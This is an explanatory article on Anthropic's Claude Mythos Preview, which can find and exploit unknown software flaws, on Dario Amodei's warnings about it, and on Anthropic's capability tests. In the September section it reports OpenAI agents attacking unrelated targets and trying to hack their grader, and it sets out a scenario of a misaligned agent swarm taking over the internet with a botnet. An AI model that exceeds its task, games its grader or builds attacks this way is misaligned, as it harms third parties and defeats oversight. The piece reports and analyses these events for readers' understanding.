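# Dario Amodei on Claude Mythos, zero-day vulnerabilities and AI cybersecurity risk

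## Zero-day vulnerabilities and the launch of Claude Mythos

Claude Mythos Preview is an AI model that the American company Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release to the public. It is a general-purpose language model, like those behind chatbots and coding assistants, but Anthropic judged it better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting unknown software flaws. Within days, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Financial Times why he considered such AI both valuable and dangerous, how soon he expected competitors to have it, and what governments should do about it.

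Amodei trained as a physicist and ran research at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, before he left to found Anthropic in 2021 with his sister Daniela and several other colleagues. Anthropic develops and sells the Claude family of models. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, in this case to develop advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Amodei therefore has direct knowledge of the technology he warns about and a commercial stake in what people believe about it.

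### How a flaw gets fixed

Suppose a volunteer named Ruth maintains a free program that several thousand clinics use to book appointments. The program should show patients only their own bookings, but because of a mistake she made years ago, one unusual kind of request makes it show everyone's. That mistake is a vulnerability, which CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, and its partners in Britain, Japan and the Netherlands define as a weakness in software, hardware or configuration that someone can exploit (*Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers*, 2026).

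The mistake does no harm by itself. To cause harm, an attacker needs an exploit, which *Explaining Security Lingo* (Prpic, 2015) describes as a way of using one or more vulnerabilities to compromise a program. An exploit may be a program or just a short list of commands. Noticing that the booking page mishandles certain requests takes a different skill from turning that flaw into a dependable way of copying the patient list, and many real flaws never yield a working exploit. Some reports don't describe a flaw at all. Ruth, who is an unpaid maintainer, loses an evening to one before discovering that the program was behaving properly. Security people call that a false positive.

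Now a security researcher finds the real mistake. If she posts it online at once, every clinic is exposed before Ruth has a fix to offer. CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps researchers and software makers work together, warns that publicizing a flaw without a remedy can give attackers the advantage. The usual answer is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells Ruth privately, gives her a deadline, and publishes the details only when a fix is out or the deadline has passed. The deadline keeps Ruth from putting off the fix indefinitely. It also limits how long the flaw stays secret, which matters because, as CISA and its partners point out, criminals may find it on their own in the meantime.

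Ruth writes a patch, a change to the program that removes the mistake. The flaw also gets an entry in a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). According to the CVE Program's *About CVE*, each vulnerability in the catalogue has one record, so that everyone can be sure they are discussing the same problem. The catalogue covers only publicly disclosed flaws. A flaw that Ruth is still repairing in private, or that a criminal is keeping secret, has no published record, so the number of CVE records is only a limited guide to how many flaws exist.

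A patch protects only those who install it, so a clinic that puts off the update until the summer remains vulnerable until then. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* therefore includes a waiting period between the release of a patch and the publication of full technical details, to give users time to install it.

### Two meanings of "zero-day"

TechTarget's *zero-day vulnerability* traces the term "zero-day" to the number of days since a program's release. "Zero-day software" was software that hackers had stolen before it came out. The number later came to mean the days a maker had had to fix a flaw, so a zero-day is a flaw the maker has had no time to fix. People have since used the term in more than one way, and in 2015 Prpic urged care with it because it had no strict definition.

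Anthropic's 7 April announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), uses "zero-day vulnerability" to mean a flaw previously unknown to the software's developers. Ruth's mistake fits that description on the day the researcher spots it, even if nobody ever attacks a clinic. Other definitions require an attack. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, defines a *zero day attack* as one that exploits a previously unknown vulnerability. Google's *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counts a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was publicly available.

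Charrier and colleagues at Google tracked 90 zero-days in 2025, against 78 in 2024 and 100 in 2023. These were flaws that attackers had used against real victims and that someone else had then detected. Anthropic reported thousands from a few weeks' work, but it was counting flaws that its model had found, most of which may never have hurt anyone. The ratio of the two figures therefore doesn't measure how much more dangerous the world became in April 2026.

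Once a flaw is public, it becomes an "n-day", where n is the number of days since disclosure. N-days can still threaten a clinic that has not updated its software.

### Why the same skill serves attacker and defender

To repair Ruth's mistake, someone must read the code closely enough to see what it does, rather than what she meant it to do, and then trigger the fault to confirm that it is real. An attacker starts with the same steps. Anthropic researchers Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the company did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to attack software. They say the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working alone, and that the improvements that made the model better at patching flaws also made it better at exploiting them. If they are right, a developer cannot simply build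 a good programming model that lacks the ability to attack software, but it can try to block dangerous requests or choose its customers.

An attacker needs only one usable flaw and one clinic that has not updated. To fix a flaw, Ruth has to confirm the report, write a patch that breaks nothing else and publish it, and then several thousand clinics have to install it. The patch also helps attackers, since anyone who compares the old code with the new can see where the mistake was. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview built working exploits from just a CVE identifier and a pointer to the change that fixed the flaw, a job that used to take a skilled researcher days or weeks. They therefore urge users to turn on automatic updates wherever possible and to treat security fixes as urgent.

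Defenders can look for flaws before attackers do, because a company can run a model over its own code before releasing it to customers. For this reason, Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to have the advantage in the long run. They expect a difficult period first, in which attackers could have the advantage if AI developers are careless about how they release their models. The long-run forecast assumes that fixes are written and installed about as fast as flaws are found, and Ruth may not be able to keep up on her own.

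Disclosure deadlines have already begun to shrink for this reason. In April 2026 Anthropic gave maintainers 90 days. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), published on 16 November, cuts that to 30 days for serious flaws and 45 for the rest, for reports made from 1 January 2027. Anthropic argues that a bug one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by another, so it no longer stays secret for three months. Arghire (2026), in *Google Project Zero Sets Course for 30-Day Disclosure Deadline*, reported a slower change at Project Zero, Google's vulnerability research team, which will go to 60 days in February 2027 and to 30 in January 2028. Shorter deadlines leave attackers less time to find an unpatched flaw, but they put more pressure on people like Ruth, as Anthropic concedes.

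### Automated bug-finding before Mythos

Automated tools were finding bugs long before language models existed. The main technique is fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program millions of randomly generated inputs to see whether any make it crash. When fuzzers first came into wide use, some people feared that they would help attackers find flaws faster, and Carlini and colleagues grant that they did. But fuzzing also became routine for defenders, and large projects now run it constantly on important free software. Anthropic's researchers cite this history when they predict that AI will favour defence too. The precedent is reasonable but imperfect. A fuzzer only produces a crash, which a person with rare skills then has to turn into an exploit, while Mythos Preview can do both.

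In 2016 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, held a cybersecurity contest between machines operating without human control. More than a hundred teams entered, and seven reached the final in Las Vegas on 4 August, where their machines spent nearly twelve hours finding flaws, patching them and probing one another for weaknesses. The winners received $2 million. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge* describes the arena as a sealed-off network running custom software written for the event. The contest showed that machines could carry out the whole cycle without people, though only on programs that no business had depended on.

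DARPA's second contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to 2025 and moved to real software. According to *SoK* (2026), a later analysis of the competition, teams had to build fully autonomous systems that used large language models to find and patch flaws. The organisers planted 63 flaws in the code for the final. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 a task. In the semi-final a year earlier, they had found 37% of the planted flaws. In the final, the systems also found 18 real vulnerabilities that nobody had planted, which is the more telling result because somebody had already thought of the planted ones.

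By early 2026 an ordinary commercial model could do this sort of work. Anthropic says that by the time its staff had confirmed a first bug in the Firefox browser and reported it to Mozilla, Firefox's maker, Claude had found fifty more inputs that caused crashes. Mozilla encouraged Anthropic to send all its findings in bulk. Claude Opus 4.6, the model Anthropic then had on general sale, accounted for 112 Firefox reports, all of them genuine according to Carlini and colleagues. In Anthropic's internal tests, however, Opus 4.6 almost never managed to build an exploit by itself. In March 2026 Charrier and colleagues, who were outside Anthropic, predicted that attackers would use AI that year to find flaws and build exploits faster, and that defenders would use it to find and patch flaws first.

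### The announcement of 7 April 2026

Anthropic's claim in April was that the gap had closed. Over a few weeks, Anthropic said, Mythos Preview had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, many of them critical, including some in every major operating system and every major web browser. It had found nearly all of them without human steering, and had built many exploits the same way. The company gave three examples:

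- a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that let an attacker crash a machine from a distance;
- a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a component that a great many programs use to handle video, in a line of code that automated tools had exercised five million times without noticing anything wrong;
- a set of flaws in Linux, which runs most of the world's servers, that the model combined so that an ordinary user could take complete control of the machine.

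Maintainers had patched all of these before the announcement. Carlini and colleagues also reported that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training had asked the model in the evening for a way into a piece of software and woken up to a complete, working exploit, which bears on who might become an attacker.

Outsiders could verify little of this at launch. Anthropic withheld the details because more than 99% of the flaws were still unpatched, and human reviewers had so far checked only 198 of the reports. The company instead published cryptographic hashes, which are short fingerprints computed from some of its unpublished reports and exploits. Once those documents are released, anyone can recompute the hashes to confirm that Anthropic had the same files in April. As the researchers point out in a footnote, a hash does not show that a file contains anything of value.

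Anthropic gave two reasons for holding the model back. First, it expected others to have similar abilities soon, perhaps including people with no commitment to using them safely, and a restricted release would let the owners of the most important software find and fix their flaws before then. Second, it lacked safeguards that could reliably detect and block the model's most dangerous outputs. It planned to test new safeguards on a forthcoming, less capable Opus model. Anthropic had no plans to make Mythos Preview generally available, but it hoped eventually to offer models of that class to everyone. Access widened later in 2026.

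Anthropic called the restricted release Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined as launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, so that they could scan their own code and open-source code. It promised to report publicly on the results within 90 days, and suggested that an independent body might be better suited to run such work in the medium term.

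Anthropic also committed up to $100 million in credits for using the model, a gift of its own product rather than cash. Participants who used up their credits would pay $25 for each million tokens (fragments of words) that the model read and $125 for each million it wrote. Anthropic also donated $4 million in cash to help the open-source maintainers who would have to deal with the vulnerability reports. Of that, $2.5 million went through the Linux Foundation to two open-source security efforts, Alpha-Omega and OpenSSF, and $1.5 million went to the Apache Software Foundation.

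Some commentators were sceptical of the announcement. Semafor's *Anthropic says Mythos model too powerful for release* (2026) quoted its technology editor, who was reminded of the Y2K scare over computer dates, except that cyber defences this time were already "abysmal". He doubted that Mythos would be the wake-up call the world needed. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, from the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, said that OpenAI had made a similar show of withholding its text generator GPT-2 in 2019, for fear of disinformation and spam, and that the world had then adjusted to much stronger models. The article said Anthropic's caution might be justified but had elements of a publicity stunt. The comparison with GPT-2 is fair about motive, since a company can profit from calling its product too dangerous to sell. It is weaker on the facts, because OpenAI was worried about what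 people might do with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic could point to years-old flaws in OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux that maintainers had already had to fix.

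## What Amodei told the Financial Times, and how he later repeated the warning

About a week after the announcement, Amodei had lunch with John Thornhill, the innovation editor of the Financial Times (FT), at an Italian restaurant in San Francisco. The FT published the interview around 17 April 2026, and Zazoom's *Dario Amodei Anthropic* (2026) carried a notice of it for Italian readers by the next day. Besides security, the two men discussed the futurist Ray Kurzweil, whose book *The Singularity Is Near* helped draw Amodei into AI, according to Browne's *Right problem, wrong solution* (2026) in the Australian magazine Inside Story. Amodei described some other AI bosses as "chaotically oriented actors" but wouldn't name them.

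The interview is good evidence of what Amodei was prepared to say in public in April 2026, but poor evidence of how capable Mythos Preview is, because Thornhill could not test the model during their lunch. It also can't settle why Amodei says what he says. Thornhill told him that many people regarded the warnings as marketing. In FT Tech Tonic's *AI Labs* (2026), a podcast episode the newspaper released on 6 May, Thornhill recalls that Amodei laughed, and adds that frightening people would be a rather peculiar way to sell a product. Amodei might have laughed whether or not the warnings were sincere.

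### What he claimed about Mythos

His argument starts from the factual claim that Mythos Preview finds serious flaws nobody knew about. Lapshin and Kotova, who summarised the interview for the business site Oninvest, attribute this claim to Anthropic and word it much as the April announcement did. Maintainers like Ruth are the best judges of it. The claim holds if they confirm most of the reports, rate them as serious and issue patches, and fails if most turn out to be false positives or harmless bugs.

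It is less clear whether the ability was new. Christina Criddle, the FT's AI correspondent, says on FT Tech Tonic that earlier models, including Anthropic's own, could already find flaws, and that the significant advance was in building exploits. If she is right, even a very large number of flaws found would not show that Mythos Preview was a great step forward. Showing that would require comparing how well several models exploit the same flaws.

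In the best-known line from the lunch, Amodei compared AI with cars and aeroplanes. Everyone sees their enormous economic value, he said, but "if they aren't built right, they can kill you." For cyber risk, the strongest evidence for the comparison would be a death that investigators traced to an AI-assisted attack, perhaps on a hospital or a power grid. The flaws that Anthropic described in April don't provide such evidence, because maintainers fixed them before anyone was known to have been harmed. If models as strong as Mythos Preview circulate for years and the attacks cause large financial losses but no deaths, the comparison will look exaggerated, at least for cyber risk.

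The comparison is also loose, because a model that writes a working exploit for a criminal is working properly, unlike a car that kills because its brakes fail. For such a model, "built right" has to include safeguards that stop the criminal from getting the exploit, in addition to sound engineering.

Amodei gave a timeframe for only one of his claims. Browne quotes the FT's statement that he suspects open-source models and Chinese developers will "replicate Mythos's capabilities" within six to twelve months, or between mid-October 2026 and mid-April 2027, counting from the interview. The FT was paraphrasing him, and "suspects" is weaker than "predicts".

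A fair test of the forecast would check whether a Chinese or freely downloadable model does as well as Mythos Preview in the same outside tests, at building exploits as well as at spotting flaws. Amodei was wrong if no such model appears by April 2027, or if one appeared before October, though in the second case the danger he described came sooner than he thought. Browne suggests that the wait might be shorter because unauthorised users had reportedly already got into Mythos Preview. But that was a failure of Anthropic's access controls, and it doesn't show how fast other developers can build such a model.

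Downloadable models, which developers call open-weight models, matter to the argument because their makers cannot take them back. Anyone can copy the trained parameters and run the model on their own machines, where the maker cannot monitor it. Some evidence suggests that attackers value this. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in September that the company had seen a number of malicious users run into Claude's safeguards and switch to open-source models, according to *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026).

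By the time of the lunch, some people were asking whether Mythos gave a private company powers that belong to states, and even whether governments should nationalise companies like Anthropic. Thornhill recalls on FT Tech Tonic that Amodei thought it too dangerous for any one company or government to control such a model alone, and that he hoped Project Glasswing could be a template for governing AI in future.

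This is partly a moral judgement, which no experiment could settle. But it rests on a factual belief that a sole owner is more likely to misuse the model or overlook its dangers than several owners who can check one another. Evidence that a government had secretly used such a model to hoard flaws would support his view. A leak through one of Anthropic's partners would count against it, because each additional user adds another way for the model to get out.

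Project Glasswing is a weak example of shared control because Anthropic chose its members. Amodei also did not want to share with everyone. Thornhill remembers him as "quite kind of excited" that the United States and other democracies could use Mythos to help "dissolve" authoritarian regimes, and says Amodei saw the model as a weapon for defending countries such as Ukraine and Taiwan. That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's earlier presentation of the programme as a way to repair software. It also gives the governments he has in mind a reason, besides safety, to want such models for themselves.

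He concluded that testing should be compulsory. Lapshin and Kotova report that he suggested leaving the standards to an outside body, perhaps the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit backed by the AI industry. He had in mind rules like those that require cars to have brakes, airbags and seat belts.

Compulsory testing makes most sense if tests before release can identify dangerous models and if companies skip or shorten voluntary tests. The case for it is weaker if the results don't predict later harm well, or if the worrying models come from developers outside the law's reach. If Chinese developers match Mythos within a year, as Amodei forecasts, an American testing rule will not stop them from releasing their models.

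### Why he expected the problem to grow

Amodei also told Thornhill that he saw no limit to AI progress. He said, "We don't see anything slowing down," and, in a passage quoted by The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO Amodei declares "there is no end to the rainbow"*, "There's no end to the rainbow. There's just the rainbow." He was convinced that what he calls the "big blob of compute" had a long way to go. *Policy on the AI Exponential*, his June 2026 essay, explains his reasoning. He writes that "scaling laws" predict that general ability increases exponentially as computing power increases, and that they have more than a decade of evidence behind them.

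The cyber warning depends on this view. Anthropic's researchers had attributed the model's hacking skill to general improvements in coding and reasoning. If they were right and general ability keeps rising, the ability to build exploits should rise with it, at other companies as well as at Anthropic. Holding back Mythos Preview could allow time for repairs, but it could not keep the ability from others for long.

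Amodei could cite Mythos as evidence that AI progress isn't slowing down, since Opus 4.6, released only a few months earlier, had almost never built an exploit by itself. But a single jump in one skill can't establish a trend.

However, fast progress at the leading company does not by itself show how quickly others will follow. If computing power is what counts, a developer with fewer chips should fall further behind, and Amodei himself supports American controls on the export of AI chips to China. Moving from "nothing is slowing down" to "others will match Mythos within a year" requires a separate, plausible assumption that an ability becomes much cheaper to reproduce once somebody has shown it is possible.

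### May and June: a deadline, and more definite harms

On 5 May Amodei appeared on stage in Lower Manhattan with Jamie Dimon, chief executive of JPMorganChase, a Project Glasswing launch partner. A few weeks earlier the US Treasury secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve had called Wall Street's chief executives to an emergency meeting about Mythos. The journalist Andrew Ross Sorkin opened by asking whether the "freakout" over AI-enabled cyberattacks was warranted. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Jamie Dimon and Dario Amodei sidestep question about whether the AI cyber 'freakout' is warranted* that neither man said yes or no. Amodei called the risks "very real", then spent several minutes explaining how things could end up better than before if everyone responded well.

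The numbers had grown since April. Amodei said an earlier model had found about 20 vulnerabilities in Firefox three months before, while Mythos had found almost 300. Anthropic had credited Opus 4.6 with 112 Firefox reports, so he was presumably counting only security flaws. He put the total across all software at "thousands, probably by now tens of thousands". Later in the conversation he dropped the "probably" and spoke of "these tens of thousands of vulnerabilities". He said Anthropic had not announced many of them, because only a small fraction had been fixed.

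Outsiders could not check that total. By early April, human reviewers had reviewed only 198 of the model's reports, so most of the tens of thousands were probably still unconfirmed candidates.

In April, Amodei had given the six-to-twelve-month estimate as a guess about competitors. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic CEO Predicts Firms Have 6 Months to Patch Software Vulnerabilities*, he now used it for the time that banks and other organisations had left to fix their software before Chinese models caught up with Mythos. He said he "would guess" that the other leading AI companies were one to three months behind. Lichtenberg points out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already come close to Mythos in a British government test.

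The two estimates are hard to reconcile. If rival companies would have the same ability by August, the safe period for repairs depended on how carefully they released their models, and could have ended well before any Chinese model arrived. Dimon said that people used to have a week or two to install a patch, and that now it had to be "like minutes". That would be difficult for Ruth's clinics, some of which leave their updates until the summer.

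In a remark from the same day, which Cyber Magazine (2026) reprinted in July, Amodei was also more definite about who would suffer, naming schools and hospitals as targets, "not to mention banks". He said the danger was "some enormous increase" in vulnerabilities, in breaches and in the financial damage from ransomware, which criminals use to lock a victim's files and demand payment. This warning is more useful than the comparison with cars because people can count breaches and add up losses. A large and lasting rise in breaches and losses, with evidence that AI was behind it, would support him, but a rise in known vulnerabilities alone would not, since defenders also find more of them when they search harder.

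In June Bloomberg published an interview recorded on 30 April, so it shows what he thought before the event with Dimon. According to a Chinese account of it, 虎嗅网's *Anthropic CEO阿莫代：AI指数级增长中的安全红线与文明契约* (2026), he repeated most of the April case, expressing worry about open models from China and support for compulsory testing and auditing of the most capable models before release. The account gives the Firefox total as 271, which fits the "almost 300" of a few days later. He also said that delaying Mythos had cost Anthropic business. This is some evidence against the charge of marketing, but it isn't decisive, because a company can lose sales on one product while its reputation improves.

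Amodei went further in his June essay than in the interviews, writing that Mythos Preview had shown "very real risks to cybersecurity", with the potential to disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. More broadly, he wrote that it "proves beyond doubt" that AI models are now tools of strategic importance to whole nations. "Proves" is too strong for the evidence he gives there. A model that can find and exploit flaws in important software could clearly disrupt a bank, but whether it would do so on a scale that matters to a nation depends on how quickly the flaws get fixed, who obtains the model and how well the bank has prepared.

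He also widened the comparison with cars and aeroplanes to include drugs, although in May he had called the US Food and Drug Administration a "cautionary tale" for slowing medical progress. The essay proposed binding tests modelled on aviation safety, with the government able to block a release. He repeated the call for government intervention that month in an ABC News interview, *Anthropic CEO calls for stronger regulation of AI* (2026). He now wanted a larger role for the state than in April, when he had suggested that an industry-backed group might set the standards. By September, in a clip posted by Rupar (2026), he was calling it "very strange" that private companies were building this technology at all and saying that government and the public needed a stake.

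### September: agents acting on their own

Until September, Amodei had mostly warned about people getting hold of a powerful model and using it for cyberattacks, such as an attack on a hospital. That month he described a different danger, in which AI systems carry out such attacks without being asked.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) responded to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. A swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, had attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had told them to attack. They had also tried to hack the system grading their work. The incident caused little damage, but Amodei feared a later swarm that was more capable and similarly misaligned, meaning similarly ready to do what its makers do not want. He wrote that in six to twelve months such a swarm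 might be capable of "taking over the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked computers under one controller. He estimated that the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars.

News reports of the warning left out a condition. *Anthropic CEO calls for immediate slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026), published on 12 September, summarised it as saying that agent swarms could take over the internet as soon as six months from then. The next day, an Associated Press report, carried by SecurityWeek as *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Give Safety Measures* (2026), gave a similar summary. Both gave the period correctly, but Amodei had written of his "worry" about what a swarm could do if its abilities grew and its misalignment stayed as bad. He did not predict a takeover, so he would not be proved wrong if none happens in 2027. Testing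 his claim would require measuring what the strongest agents can do by September 2027, on a sealed network rather than the real internet.

Amodei gave a figure of six to twelve months in both April and September, but the April forecast was about when others would have a model as good as Mythos Preview, while the September one was about what the strongest models anywhere might do between March and September 2027. In April and June he had called for compulsory testing of models. By September he wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer and safety work could not keep pace.

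Many security specialists were unconvinced. Sabin notes that Amodei gave few specifics about how a takeover would happen, and that OpenAI's agents had misbehaved during a hacking test that switched off their safety classifiers, the filters meant to catch dangerous behaviour. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify told her that taking over the whole internet would be nearly impossible, and expensive, because it runs on so many different networks and technologies. Greg Notch of Expel called the idea "far-fetched" and complained that Amodei had not shown how the concept would become reality.

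Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, made a more technical objection. An ordinary botnet costs its owner very little because it runs on other people's machines, but a swarm of AI agents needs models and a great deal of computing power. If the agents run on a commercial model, the company can notice and cut them off, and if they run on an open-weight model, somebody has to pay for the computers. Lee called this "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet". His argument is good for a criminal gang's swarm but weaker for the one Amodei described, because a swarm that escaped from an AI company would start on that company's computers, and one able to break into data centres might not have to pay for more.

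Others thought the danger was real at a smaller scale. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that persistent swarms could already do many billions of dollars of damage, because compromising a few widely used software providers would be enough to have effects around the world. Later in September, ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) reported that runaway bots had especially alarmed researchers over the summer, and that in at least one case bots had coordinated with each other online. The critics are persuasive about "the entire internet", which Amodei never explained in practical terms, but less so about the financial damage, since an attack could cost hundreds of billions of dollars without affecting most of the internet.

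At the end of November he returned to the subject in calmer language. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that whether criminals can use an AI system for a cyberattack depends on what safeguards its developers build and how they test them. He adds that the same systems, well directed, are likely to be among the best defences against AI that others build carelessly or misuse. He thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero. He set out five principles for legislation, including testing and a slower pace, and rejected a complete stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". This account applies much better to a company like Anthropic, which runs its models on computers it controls and can change the safeguards when they fail, than to open-weight models, which anyone can download and try to strip of their safeguards.

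## Anthropic's own tests of Mythos Preview

Most of what Amodei said about Mythos Preview in April was based on about a month of testing by a small team at Anthropic. Carlini and colleagues published the main results on the day of the announcement, and Anthropic added details in the model's system card, the safety report it issues with a major release. Both documents are far more specific than the interviews, but they are a company's assessment of its own product, so the design of each test matters as much as the score.

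### Why the testers looked for unknown flaws

AI developers usually measure hacking skill with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems with known answers. By April the existing ones had become too easy. On Cybench, a set of puzzles from hacking competitions, Mythos Preview solved all 35 problems that Anthropic used, on each of ten attempts. Opus 4.6 also had a perfect score, according to *Section 3*, an online summary that gives the figures from the system card's charts. But on CyberGym, in which a model has to trigger 1,507 known flaws from short descriptions, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%.

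A model tested on known flaws may also succeed from memory rather than skill, because its training text may include an article explaining how to exploit them. Carlini and colleagues saw signs of this when Mythos Preview, working on some known Linux flaws, referred in a few cases to published walkthroughs. Zero-days avoid this problem because nobody has written about flaws that are still unknown. The model may still have read about similar mistakes in other programs, but so have human experts.

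The team looked mainly for memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it should leave alone. Operating systems and browsers are prone to them because much of their code is in C and C++, which do little to prevent them. Memory errors are also easy to confirm because an automatic tool can catch one as it happens, so the testers could tell real flaws from invented ones without trusting the model.

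Ruth's booking mistake is different because her program shows patients too much without ever crashing or touching the wrong memory. Only someone who knows what the program is supposed to do can tell that anything is wrong. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found many flaws like hers, including ways to get into an account without its password, but they concede that they could not check these nearly as reliably as memory errors. The best evidence from April is therefore about memory errors, and it may not apply to the sort of software Ruth writes.

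### Two comparisons with earlier models

Criddle thought the real advance was in building exploits. Anthropic had a good way to check this, because its work with Mozilla had given it a collection of crashes that Opus 4.6 had found in Firefox 147, all of which Mozilla fixed in the next version. Opus 4.6 had turned them into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times, and in another 29 attempts it gained only partial control of the program.

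An attempt counted as a working exploit only if the model made Firefox's JavaScript engine, the component that runs the code in web pages, copy a secret file to another folder. JavaScript cannot do that by itself, so success meant the model was running its own instructions on the machine. Anthropic sorted the crashes into 50 groups and gave Mythos Preview five attempts starting from each. The model succeeded in 72% of the 250 attempts.

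Anthropic noticed that almost all of the model's 181 successful Firefox exploits relied on the same two flaws, which it picked out as promising wherever it started. When the testers removed those flaws and repeated the exercise, Mythos Preview still gained at least partial control in 85% of attempts, but its rate of full success was 4%, according to *Section 3*. Across both versions of the test, it exploited four distinct flaws, while Opus 4.6 could exploit only one, and did so unreliably. Mythos Preview's reliability improved far more than the range of flaws it could exploit, though the limited range might not matter to an attacker, who needs only one dependable exploit.

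Anthropic also ran the test without Firefox's sandbox, a barrier that keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer, and without some of the browser's other defences. A real attacker would have to get past all of these. Carlini and colleagues say that Mythos Preview broke through such barriers in other browser work, some of it with their help, but they withheld the details because nobody had yet fixed the flaws.

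The second comparison used up-to-date software, so the models had to find the flaws as well as exploit them. Anthropic gave each model one try at each of roughly 7,000 entry points (places where a program takes in data from outside) across about a thousand open-source projects. It graded the worst result on a five-step scale, from a crash to the attacker taking full control of the program.

Opus 4.6 and the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 each caused about 250 to 275 crashes on the two lowest steps and reached the third step once, but went no further. Mythos Preview caused 595 crashes on the two lowest steps, a handful on the third and fourth, and ten full takeovers. Simple crashes a little more than doubled, while takeovers went from none to ten, which fits Criddle's account well. Ten in 7,000 is a low rate, but the ten programs had every available fix installed, and a criminal could try each entry point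 more than once.

### The old flaws, and what they cost to find

The OpenBSD flaw dated from 1998 and was in the part of the system that handles internet traffic. The code failed to check one value, and a later calculation gave the wrong answer if that value was extreme enough. Neither mistake normally did harm without the other, which may be why people missed them for 27 years. Together they let a remote attacker crash the machine repeatedly, but not take control of it.

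Carlini and colleagues say the run that found this flaw cost under $50, but they warn against relying on that number. It was one of about a thousand runs over the OpenBSD code, and nobody could have known beforehand which would succeed. The whole search cost just under $20,000, which is the figure to compare with a security expert's fee.

The thousand runs also produced several dozen other findings, most of them less serious than the crash, so the average cost was a few hundred dollars per finding. That is cheap, and it would be cheap for a criminal gang too. The figure leaves out the wages of the people who checked the findings and the time of the volunteers who had to fix them.

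In FFmpeg, the video component, the model found that the code used a particular value to mean "nothing here yet", but an abnormal video could contain a real item with the same value, and the program would confuse the two. A programmer introduced the underlying mistake in 2003, but the flaw is counted as 16 years old because a rewrite in 2010 made it dangerous. A malicious video could crash the program. Anthropic did not rate the flaw critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to turn into a working exploit. Finding it was impressive because so many people and tools had already examined the code, but it is poor evidence of danger. The search took several hundred runs, cost about $10,000, and found other FFmpeg flaws, three of which the maintainers had fixed by April.

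The Linux findings matter more for security. Linux has layers of defence, so one memory error usually lets an attacker do only one forbidden thing, such as read private data. Mythos Preview combined two, three or sometimes four flaws to do what none of them allowed alone. The team had nearly a dozen examples, each of which gave an ordinary user administrator control of the machine. The closest indication of what such an exploit costs is one that the model built from older Linux flaws with published fixes, which took less than a day and cost under $2,000.

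All these Linux exploits required the attacker to already have access to the machine. The model also found flaws that an attacker could trigger remotely, but after several thousand scans it had failed to exploit any of them because the defences stopped it. It also failed to exploit a flaw in a program that cloud companies use to keep their customers' machines separate.

Mythos Preview found a more serious flaw in FreeBSD, a relative of OpenBSD. The 17-year-old code copied more data than it had left room for, and the model built an exploit that gave anyone on the internet complete control of a server running a common file-sharing service. This took several hours and no human help after the initial request. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that the usual protections happened not to apply to that piece of code, and that an outside company had got Opus 4.6 to exploit the same flaw with a person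 guiding it. In this case, the new model's advantage was that it didn't need an expert, which matters a good deal if most criminals lack expert help.

### From 198 reports to "thousands"

As of 7 April, the figure of thousands of serious flaws was an extrapolation from 198 checked reports. The model had written a very large number of reports, each rating the severity of a flaw, and Anthropic had hired security contractors to check reports before it sent them to maintainers. The contractors gave exactly the same severity as the model in 89% of the 198 reports and were within one level of it in 98%. Carlini and colleagues reasoned that if the rest held up equally well, they would have more than a thousand further critical flaws and thousands rated high, the next level down, but they acknowledged that they could not be certain.

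Anthropic sent the contractors the reports that looked most severe, which is a bigger problem than the sample size. If the 198 reports had been picked at random, chance alone would shift the 89% agreement by only about four points either way. But a model may be good at recognising a glaring flaw and worse at judging a doubtful one, in which case agreement would be lower on less severe reports. Agreement would also have been higher if the contractors could see the model's rating before choosing their own. The contractors were working for Anthropic, so they were not independent. The number of flaws that maintainers later confirmed and fixed is a better measure.

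More than 99% of the flaws were unpatched at launch, so readers had to take nearly all of this on trust. As a partial remedy, Anthropic published fifteen hashes of reports and exploits for browsers, operating systems, encryption software, a phone's lock screen and other targets. It promised to release each document once the maintainers had dealt with the flaw, and no later than 135 days after reporting it to them. Anyone can then check that the document matches its April hash, and experts can judge whether the flaw was as bad as Anthropic said.

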